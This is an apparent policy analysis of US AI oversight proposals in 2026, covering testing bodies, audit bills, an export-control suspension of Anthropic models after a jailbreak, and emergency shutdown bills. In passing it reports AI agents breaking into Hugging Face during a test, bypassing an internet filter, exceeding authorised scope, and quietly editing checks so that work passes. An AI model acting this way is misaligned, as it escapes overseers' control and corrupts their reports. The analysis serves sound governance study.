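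AI tools save the most time on the reading that testers now do themselves. An evaluator may have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem, guessed, or failed because the question was faulty. In October 2026, AISI released Transect, an open-source tool that helps people follow what an agent did and decide which parts to examine closely. Such tools don't speed up security clearances or agreements with developers, and officials have to check that the tool doesn't share the blind spots of the model being tested.

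The claim that expertise cannot be bought quickly is therefore too strong for testing, though it holds for the judgement and legal standing that a licensing body needs. IFP estimates that a CAISI able to do everything the administration has asked of it would cost $84 million a year, and a minimal one $26 million. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027. If there is a one in twenty chance that officials need and use the findings, as assumed for compute reports, that use would have to save $1.7 billion for each year of spending for the full version to pay for itself. That is about the loss from needlessly idling $100 billion of equipment for a month. This calculation leaves out any everyday benefit from the tests.

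### Audit laws and licensing bills

Few of the schemes that legislators have adopted or proposed are licences to release a model.

| Scheme | What it does or would do | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Brings outside audits into a state's frontier AI law | Audits |
| California AB 1405 | Makes AI auditors enrol with a state agency | Register of auditors |
| California SB 813 | Lets the state approve private bodies that certify developers | Licence for auditors |
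| Great American AI Act (draft) | Makes frontier developers hire an auditor that CAISI has licensed | Licence for auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Has licensed assessors examine developers, alongside a power to suspend models | Licence for auditors |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Forbids deployment by developers that stay out of a federal testing programme | Licence to release |

AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is the most modest of the California proposals. It would create a public list of auditors and a place to send complaints, which would cost little and show a later legislature who is doing the audits. SB 813, introduced in 2025, originally encouraged developers to seek certification by offering them a defence in some lawsuits over harm their models cause. Under that version, a weak certifier would be dangerous because a developer with an undeserved certificate would have less to fear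 from the courts.

The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for CAISI. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's advice, according to Transformer. The draft stalled because most Democrats thought it overrode too much state law. A smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most House committee rules allow. Charlie Bullock thinks CAISI could then do what it does now "but maybe a little bit better".

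The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing the largest models. A company that deployed one without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based partly on what it learned, so the bill combines restriction with research. Winter and Bullock say people in Washington have treated it as a messaging bill with no serious chance of passing.

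A permit needs more staff than a testing programme does, because every shortage turns into a queue. In the simplest model of a queue, where applications arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average wait from application to decision is

1/(μ − λ) years

where μ is the number of models the office can assess in a year and λ is the number that arrive. An office that can assess 24 models and receives 20 takes three months on average. If two more arrive each year, the average doubles to six months. If the office instead hires enough people to assess 30, it falls to about five weeks with 20 arrivals. A testing body without a permit system can deal with the same overload by skipping the less worrying models.

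Requiring permits before the office is ready therefore works badly whatever the rule for late decisions. With a six-month queue, OpenAI's rule would let models out before they are reviewed, making the permit nearly meaningless, while Sanders and Casar's bill would make developers wait, creating an unintended pause. Building testing capacity first avoids both problems and costs much less than either.

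### Private regulators and their public supervisor

A government short of experts could let private bodies do most of the regulating. Before he joined OpenAI, Dean Ball proposed that the state authorise private organisations to set and check safety standards. Developers that chose to join one would gain protection from some lawsuits. *Regulatory Markets*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private regulators, and that each developer be required to buy oversight from one of them.

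Private regulators can pay market salaries, and Winter and Bullock expect them to adopt AI tools more easily than public agencies will. They accept that private governance may matter as much as public rules, and for now they would limit most public bodies to coordination. But they point out that both schemes for private regulation include a capable, well-funded public office that licenses the regulators and can revoke their licences.

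Private regulation reduces the number of experts a government needs, but the ones it keeps must be good, because developers prefer lenient regulators and can choose their own. In a hypothetical example, an auditor can win $2 million of extra business by passing a weak safety plan, and would lose $10 million in future profits if it lost its licence. Leniency is profitable unless the chance of being caught is above 20 per cent. If the public supervisor's staff recognise half of the bad audits they recheck, they have to recheck about 40 per cent of all audits to deter it. If they recognise nine out of ten, about 22 per cent is enough.

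In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily pledged to take embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. These testers would see models long before release and learn the company's systems well enough to notice changes. A state that later wanted inspectors could recruit people with this experience and start inspections sooner.

For now, however, AI companies decide what outside evaluators may examine, as OpenAI did with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, has discussed having auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. That would solve the problem if officials had the capacity to verify compliance, which depends on CAISI's budget.

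### Captured testers and uninformative tests

The quick ways to get expertise depend on the companies that the experts would judge. AISI says that its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team and that it has research leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. These people know the systems because they helped build them or worked with those who did. Some will want to go back, and a tester who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to be lenient with it. Scale AI's position is even more awkward because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 per cent of it in 2025.

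Rules can reduce the danger without excluding everyone who understands the subject. A government could keep a seconded tester away from a former employer's models and require a waiting period before a return to industry, but it would have to apply such rules evenly. People attributed Burns's removal from CAISI partly to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, and it showed other candidates that they could lose the job because of their last employer, whatever they did in it.

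Politicians can capture a testing body as easily as companies can. Critics told the Associated Press that closer White House control might lead officials to alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes, while others thought it might bring CAISI more attention and money. Publication would let outsiders judge which was happening, but CAISI has stopped publishing, and the administration has kept its voluntary testing framework private since completing it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A testing body has good reasons to withhold instructions for a cyberattack, but it can publish its methods and verdicts without them.

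Even in an honest test, a weak score may mean only that the testers did not find the right tools and instructions for the model. Testing AI agents is also risky, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. In October 2026, UK AISI announced changes to make its own tests of dangerous abilities more secure.

Rare behaviour is the hardest to catch. If a model does something dangerous once in a thousand tasks, 500 tests have a 61 per cent chance of missing it. Testers need about 3,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If each test takes an hour to read, that is about a year and a half of one person's work on a single kind of failure. Meanwhile, a model performing a million tasks a day would fail this way a thousand times a day. CAISI's agreements allow it to keep testing models after release. Continued testing and mandatory monitoring by companies will catch more of these rare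 failures than a single evaluation before release.

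## Whether emergency powers should exist before an emergency

If tests show that a released model is dangerous, someone needs the authority to stop it. Congress has never passed an emergency power for AI, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law instead. That episode is the best evidence so far of what a power written for AI emergencies might add.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend software against attack. Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from both models, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees (Anthropic,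 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its older models running.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

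Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to his letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Indian Express (2026) reports that his second letter listed conditions Anthropic had agreed to: looking for and fixing security risks in the models, telling the government about malicious activity, and working with it on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models".

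The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The government believed it gave Fable's users abilities like those of Mythos 5, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code.

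Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but how the order ended supports its account. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. That was enough for Commerce to restore access. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

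However, Commerce had to decide before anyone had done most of this checking. If the jailbreak had unlocked all of the model's capabilities, even a few days' delay might have been harmful. Officials lacked a quick way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one.

### What the export law could not do

The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule needs, according to Lawfare. Just Security reports that the department had regularly sent these letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

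The legal argument was shaky. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But chatbot users receive the model's answers, while the model stays on the company's computers. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the letter targeted the models themselves, and that the government had previously said potential access does not count as a release. Gizmodo reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". An API lets other software use a model. BIS has the same difficulty with rented chips, because there too it needs an export law to cover a service.

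Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's BIS, told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). The 2018 act also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court. Members of the House wrote to Lutnick that his action against one model raised questions for the whole American AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

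A power designed for AI emergencies could have been better targeted than export law, though hardly faster. The government acted three days after the release and gave Anthropic an hour and a half to comply. But export law separates people by nationality, which has little to do with who would misuse a hacking tool. The order cut off American security teams that were using Mythos 5 to repair software. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital could not.

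The order would probably also have ended sooner if officials had stated what would satisfy them. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company had to identify the problem before fixing it. Because nothing limited what Commerce could ask for in return for lifting the order, a dispute about one jailbreak produced a commitment covering models that did not yet exist. Anthropic presents its cooperation as a mixture of existing work and its own proposals, but even if that is right, the company was negotiating while its best products were switched off.

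Lutnick wrote afterwards that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although no law requires anyone's approval to release a model. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. OpenAI complied, but said this should not become the long-term default.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to replace improvised emergency responses with procedures set in advance. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu wrote in defence of the bill.

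The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through CISA, its cybersecurity agency, and would have to consider also requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version.

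The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that one of four kinds of "covered incident" had occurred:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- A model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
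- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would carry it out, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where possible and confirm that it had finished, and officials would then check. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

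Ignoring an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. That would be ruinous for a company earning $500 million a year from a model, or about $1.4 million a day. A company earning $50 billion a year makes about $137 million a day and would lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. The department could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order. But the fine is weakest against the largest developers, which are the most likely to have the most dangerous models.

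Companies can already do much of what the technical requirement describes. Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers within hours to avoid breaking the law, but it lacked a finer control that could have kept most users connected. The useful part of the bill is therefore the part about suspending particular accounts and patterns of use, though such controls don't work on models whose weights have been published.

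### Whether the bill would reach the cases behind it

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says that the bill addresses the problems caused by the Hugging Face attack and the export controls on Anthropic, but on a plain reading the bill probably covers neither.

In the Anthropic case, people tricked a model into helping them. The model did not resist a shutdown or hide anything from its monitors, and nobody reported any damage. A lawyer could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but the bill's examples are all of models acting against their operators. Fable 5 was also three days old. If the $500 million must come from that model, the bill would not have covered it until 2027 at the earliest, because it had no revenue in the previous year. Homeland Security could change the definition by rule,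 and would need to do so to cover new models, whose faults people know least about.

The Hugging Face attack falls outside the bill for other reasons. All four kinds of incident count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability. Anadolu Agency concluded that the attack would not necessarily have activated the law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers systems offered to outsiders, while the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

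The attack arguably fell outside the bill's exemption for red-teaming. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it does not define. The drafters could solve the problem by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment and by covering models that a company uses internally. Even then, an order could only have made another attack less likely, because this one ended a week before OpenAI realised that the attackers were its own agents.

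In ordinary use, by contrast, the triggers are very broad, and only one of the four requires any harm. A coding agent that can't make a program pass its checks might quietly edit the checks and leave the edit out of its report, which could count as hiding an action from a monitoring mechanism. METR's finding that models routinely try to cheat on hard tasks suggests that such conduct is common. Homeland Security might then have grounds for an order against almost any large developer in almost any month, and the proportionality requirement would be the main limit on such orders.

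### The FRONTIER Act and the Defense Production Act

The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same week by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, puts a narrower trigger on a wider power.

| | June export-control letter | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | Commerce |
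| What must be true | Officials decide that exports need a licence | A covered incident has occurred | A catastrophic risk is present or impending |
| What officials can stop | Access by foreign nationals | Use of a model that a company offers to others | Development, release and internal use |
| How long it lasts | Until Commerce withdraws it | No limit in the bill | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
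| Where a company can appeal | Very limited court review | The department, then an appeals court | A hearing in the department, then a district court |

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials may raise that threshold but not lower it, so the power would not cover a model trained with less computation, even if it became dangerous.

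The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, but a final order would require written findings. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it and describe any fix that would be sufficient. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Fines could reach $10 million per violation per day, and deliberate violations would be crimes.

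This power could have covered OpenAI's test, because it applies to development and internal use, and the list of dangerous conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks. But the break-in did little damage, so the Secretary would have had to argue that the next one could plausibly cost more than $1 billion.

For Fable 5, the answer depends on how lawyers read two clauses. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and Anthropic could point out that rival models on public sale gave the same help. But a separate exemption covers only information available from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model like Fable 5), so the government could reply that getting the same help from a rival model does not excuse Fable 5. Either way, a few minor vulnerabilities would have been weak evidence for predicting a catastrophe. An order could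 also have targeted a particular use of the model, which would have spared most customers.

The FRONTIER Act is unsuited to a long halt. Keeping one model off the market for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, and each renewal would require a new finding. These requirements are a good protection against abuse, but they also mean the power could not replace the worldwide off switch that MIRI wants.

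The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the older alternative. It gives the president the power to demand information, which BIS relied on for compute reporting, and also to put government orders ahead of a company's other customers and allocate scarce materials. Congress designed it to make companies produce more for national defence, so it is better suited to forcing a company to supply a model than to making it stop developing one. A president who wanted to use it to slow or stop development would have to argue, for instance, that national defence required moving chips away from a training run. That might work in a war, but a court could easily doubt it in peacetime.

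### The case against having the power

Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers off their list because they feared abuse. They note that such powers were for years a central topic in work on AI governance, because the classic disasters, such as a superintelligence escaping control or terrorists using AI to design a virus, call for fast action by the executive. Their view has shifted as AI systems have become more capable and control over them more valuable.

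Emergency powers created for good reasons can also be used for bad ones, as the Department of War's contract dispute with Anthropic illustrates. The government tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", which Lawfare calls legally dubious. Winter and Bullock describe two actions that officials took or threatened: shutting the company out of the defence industry's supply chains and forcing it to modify a model. They point out that a government might need to take the same actions quickly in a real emergency.

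This counts heavily against a vague power, but officials can act even without a new power. In June they had no emergency law and stopped two models anyway. The m in the test should therefore measure how much *extra* misuse a new law would cause. In an invented example, officials raise three false alarms in ten years, and under the export law each one shuts a model down for 18 days, 54 days in total. A new law requires officials to state the problem and the fix, which cuts each shutdown to six days. If the new law replaces the old one, it does less harm as long as officials raise fewer than nine false alarms in the same period. If both laws remain and officials use each of them three times, the total is 72 days, which is worse than under the export law alone.

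A new power should therefore close off the older ways of restricting a model. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this by making its orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who cited foreign spies instead could still send an export-control letter, and the June letter might have survived on that ground. The clause also wouldn't stop the White House from asking a company to hold a model back, as it asked OpenAI.

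Time limits stop an order from becoming permanent by neglect, but a 45-day limit would not have shortened an 18-day suspension. Court review helps only if it is quick. Suppose a suspended model would earn $20 million a day, and the company is certain to win a lawsuit that takes 30 days. Fighting the order would cost the company $600 million in lost revenue, while settling in five days would cost $100 million, so it would accept any demand that costs less than $500 million, even an unjustified one. If a judge ruled within six days, the company would give up no more than $20 million to avoid the case. The FRONTIER Act provides for an expedited hearing, and a deadline of a few days for the decision would help companies more than the right to appeal to a higher court.

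The FRONTIER Act also requires a technical assessment before the Secretary makes a finding, but only if the department has already published methods for one. The Secretary must consult the new under secretary for AI security but may overrule that official. The Kill Switch Act requires consultation with two other departments, though not their agreement. Neither bill requires anyone outside the president's control to confirm the danger before an order takes effect.

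Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Requiring such a finding, or a judge's approval within a few days, for a full suspension would be an easy improvement, because a president who wanted to punish a company would first have to persuade someone else. In a true emergency, the requirement would cause little delay, since a provisional order could take effect while the assessor worked.

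### Whether officials would use it

An emergency power has no effect if officials won't use it, however well Congress drafts it. President Trump's statements in September 2026 suggest that his administration would be reluctant to use one. When Amodei and other chief executives called for slower development, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reports. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed an accord instead. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it is voluntary and can't be enforced in court.

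The same administration had stopped two models within 72 hours of their release. The kind of danger seems to explain the difference. The administration acted quickly when foreigners might gain a hacking tool, but it has resisted general limits on what American companies build. So q is probably high for a model that could help a hostile government, and much lower for one that is escaping its developer's control inside an American data centre. The Kill Switch Act's triggers were written for the second danger. A statute also outlasts the president who signs it, which affects both sides of the test because a later president may be more willing both to use the power well and to abuse it.

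The choice of department matters too. The Kill Switch Act gives the power to Homeland Security, acting through CISA, which waited weeks for access to Mythos Preview. Officials who have never examined a frontier model will probably hesitate or defer to the developer. Commerce has CAISI, which tests models, but those tests seem to have had little influence on the June decision.

People who doubt that emergency powers are needed can point out that companies have paused work voluntarily. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic temporarily halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and queried an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*,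 2026). The company then announced a much broader pause. By the end of the month it had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

These pauses were costly, and the companies deserve some credit for them. But the pauses came after a failure and ended when the company chose, and outsiders could not check them. A government power adds most when a company disagrees that its model is dangerous, or agrees but fears losing ground to its rivals. The second problem became plainer in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions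 to avoid slowing development* (2026). A single company's fear of losing ground is reasonable, but it makes voluntary pauses least likely when the race is closest.

An order against one developer only partly solves this, because its rivals keep working. Developers would have more reason to accept orders if the same published conditions applied to all of them.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Published conditions would also help with both q and m. Officials would find it harder to ignore an agreed condition if they had to justify doing nothing, and harder to claim that they acted for safety when the condition had not occurred. Winter and Bullock's if-then rules are a general form of this idea. Such rules were missing in June, when Amazon had a finding and Anthropic had an explanation, but the government had no scale on which to compare them.

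Anthropic has since proposed a scale for jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others helping to develop it. It would score a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the June technique would have scored very low on the first. The scale looks sensible, but companies drafted it and would be scoring their own products. A government could adopt the scale and have CAISI or a licensed assessor apply it.

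Even a good test will produce many false alarms because serious cases are rare. Suppose five in every hundred reported jailbreaks are truly dangerous, and a quick check catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag about 14 reports, of which only about a third will be dangerous. If a second, independent check of the same quality must agree, about five flagged reports will remain, four of them dangerous, but the two checks together will miss nearly one dangerous report in five. With these numbers, the best rule is to let the first check trigger a mild step, such as slowing the model or blocking one kind of request, and to suspend the model only if the second check agrees.

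Under both bills, a cabinet secretary makes the final decision and can ignore any trigger. Congress could instead make the mild step take effect automatically when the assessors agree, and continue unless the Secretary tells Congress in writing why it should stop. This would suit dangers that a testing body can measure, such as a model's ability to help with hacking. It would work poorly for loss of control, because nobody has a reliable test for it and a false trigger could be as harmful as a missed one.

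Rehearsing a shutdown would cost even less than legislation. After the June order, businesses found out over a weekend which of their tools depended on Fable 5, and Greenberg Traurig largely advised clients to list those connections and decide what would replace them. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut a model down, but not to practise doing so. In a yearly drill, each developer could move a small share of its customers to an older model for an hour. This would show officials, before they had to sign an order, whether the fallback works and which hospitals or banks it fails.

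Neither bill has become law. Lieu wants a vote on his bill before this Congress ends on 3 January, but it is still in committee. Trahan published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November, but the new text is not yet public.

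## Which measures would pay off if AI risk turned out low

An emergency power does little in a decade without emergencies. Some of the other preparatory measures may be useful every year, which matters to legislators who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated but have to vote on the measures anyway. Setting p, the chance that a restriction proves justified, to zero shows which ones they could support. The saving from a timely limit then drops out of the test, and a measure passes only if its everyday benefit exceeds its cost plus the expected harm from misuse:

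b > c + m

### Three ways for the risk to be low

Progress could stall and leave models about as capable as they are in late 2026. They would still be useful to criminals, since Mythos Preview has already found thousands of unknown software flaws. AI could instead become very powerful and prove safe. Bullock considers this possible because companies have reasons to make their systems safe and broadly aligned with what people want. Governments would still buy such systems and compete over them. Or AI could cause only ordinary harms, such as fraud, outages and cyberattacks, which police, engineers and insurers already deal with.

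These futures can overlap, since a stall in AI progress wouldn't stop fraud, but the value of each measure differs between them. Chip tracking is most valuable if AI is powerful and safe, because chips are then a source of national strength. Incident reporting is most valuable if ordinary harms are common.

The best-known case for expecting a future close to the third is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and they worry more about job losses, mass surveillance and concentrated power than about a system that escapes control. They describe catastrophe from AI systems pursuing unintended goals as a speculative risk, meaning that research could show the true risk is zero. Astronomers faced similar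 uncertainty in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question.

They also think nobody can put a meaningful number on p, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. People who agree can still use the test with p set to zero, since that doesn't require estimating the danger. For everyone else the test is too strict, because a measure can be worth taking as insurance even if it turns out not to be needed.

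### Energy efficiency and the $20 bill

The IPCC calls a way of cutting emissions "no regrets" if its benefits cover its costs even without counting the climate damage avoided, which is equivalent to setting p to zero. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives several reasons why such options might exist: markets work imperfectly, cutting carbon often also cleans the local air, and a government can use the money from a carbon tax to lower more harmful taxes.

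Energy efficiency is the usual example of a measure that pays off even if the risk it addresses turns out low. In 2009 the consultancy McKinsey claimed that the United States could invest $520 billion in efficiency and save more than $1.2 trillion. Economists found this hard to believe, because households and firms don't usually ignore profits that large. Allcott and Greenstone (2012), in *Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?*, compare the claim to saying the ground is littered with $20 bills that nobody has picked up.

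Their model separates the possible explanations. In simplified form, an owner invests in efficiency when

γV − ξ > K

where V is the present value of the energy saved and K is the upfront cost. The weight γ is below 1 if the owner overlooks some of the savings or can't borrow at a fair rate. The term ξ stands for costs that engineers leave out, such as a week of dust and disruption. Suppose engineers say that insulating a house would cost $1,000 and save energy worth $1,300, but the owner doesn't do it.

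| Possible explanation | Left side of the formula | Would a push to insulate leave the owner better off? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner notices only 70% of the savings | $910 | Yes, by $300 |
| The disruption is worth $400 to avoid | $900 | No |
| The real savings are 58% of the estimate | $754 | No |

Field trials mostly support the second and third explanations. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2015) studied the largest American programme for insulating homes, using about 30,000 households in Michigan. For every $2 the programme spent, engineers had predicted savings of about $2.50, but households saved only about $1. The researchers checked whether people had used the improvements to keep their homes warmer, and found no significant rise in indoor temperatures. Even counting the benefits to the rest of society, the programme's annual return was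 about −9.5 per cent.

Other programmes did better, though none met its forecasts. *Energy Efficiency Delivers Lower than Expected Savings*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, reviews nine evaluations in the United States and Mexico. The best result was 63 per cent of the expected savings. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Residential Energy Efficiency Programs* (Allcott and Greenstone, 2017) reports an experiment with 100,000 households. It found no sign that people were misinformed or inattentive, but it did find large costs and benefits that don't appear on an energy bill. Society lost 18 cents for every dollar of subsidy.

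Efficiency advocates dispute some of this. ACEEE's *Comments on “Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?”* (2012) criticised Allcott and Greenstone's 2012 paper, which they revised in response to some of the points. Savings still fall short of forecasts often enough to justify a margin of safety. If even the best programme delivered only 63 per cent of its forecast, a measure's predicted benefit should be at least 1.6 times (c + m) before anyone calls it no-regret. That margin is only a rough guide for AI, where nobody has run comparable trials.

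### The five measures without the danger

The table applies the test to the five measures, with a separate row for licences to release models. Dollar figures are rough annual estimates, and "judgement" marks entries for which no figure exists.

| Measure | b | c | m | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reporting | Small: some help with export controls and grid planning (judgement) | $3.5 million: company staff and ten analysts | May exceed c: a leak would help thieves (judgement) | Doubtful |
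| Chip tracking | Depends on the value of export controls: less smuggling (judgement) | $9 million: staff who follow up late replies | Moderate: some foreign buyers may choose other suppliers (judgement) | If export controls are worthwhile |
| Testing capacity | Fairly large: cyber defence and better government purchases (judgement) | $26 million to $84 million: specialists and computing | Small: testers can't block a release (judgement) | Probably |
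| Licences to release models | Small: ordinary law covers most harms (judgement) | Large: every covered model waits in a queue (judgement) | Large: officials could favour some firms (judgement) | No |
| Incident reporting, wide definition | Moderate: warns other possible victims (judgement) | $4 million: writing and reading 500 reports | Small: bad publicity for honest firms (judgement) | Probably |
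| Emergency powers | Small: shorter false alarms (judgement) | Small until used: shutdown controls and drills (judgement) | Large: pressure on disfavoured companies (judgement) | No, unless they replace cruder powers |

Utilities would probably learn little about new demand from compute reports like those in the abandoned BIS rule. A cluster at the rule's threshold would contain about 100,000 H100 chips and, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling, draw 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. But a utility hears about a site that large years in advance, when the developer asks for a connection, and the rule covered only the next six months. A national register could still help utilities notice when a developer has asked several of them to supply the same project.

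Regular reports from chip operators could help enforce export controls even if AI risk turned out low. Under the Commerce Department's November rule, an operator may need a licence when it starts serving a China-based company with chips it already has (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Sales records can't reveal such a change, but operators' reports could. Reports from American developers about their own training runs would help much less.

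The result depends mainly on the possible harm from a leak. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a leak that costs companies $500 million adds $5 million a year to the expected cost, which is more than the staff cost. Officials could remove most of that danger by not asking how companies protect their weights. That information would help if the state later had to stop a thief from running a dangerous model, but it has little everyday use.

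**Chip tracking.** The yearly cost in the table assumes a million chips and 100 false alarms a day, as in the earlier example. If each alarm took two hours to handle, the work would take about 37 people and cost about $9 million a year. Smugglers move perhaps a billion dollars' worth of chips a year, so tracking that stopped most of this trade would be worth its cost if keeping the chips out of China were worth more than about 1 per cent of their price. Congress clearly thinks it is worth much more. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that the chip security bill is one of three export measures in the defence package, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backs all three.

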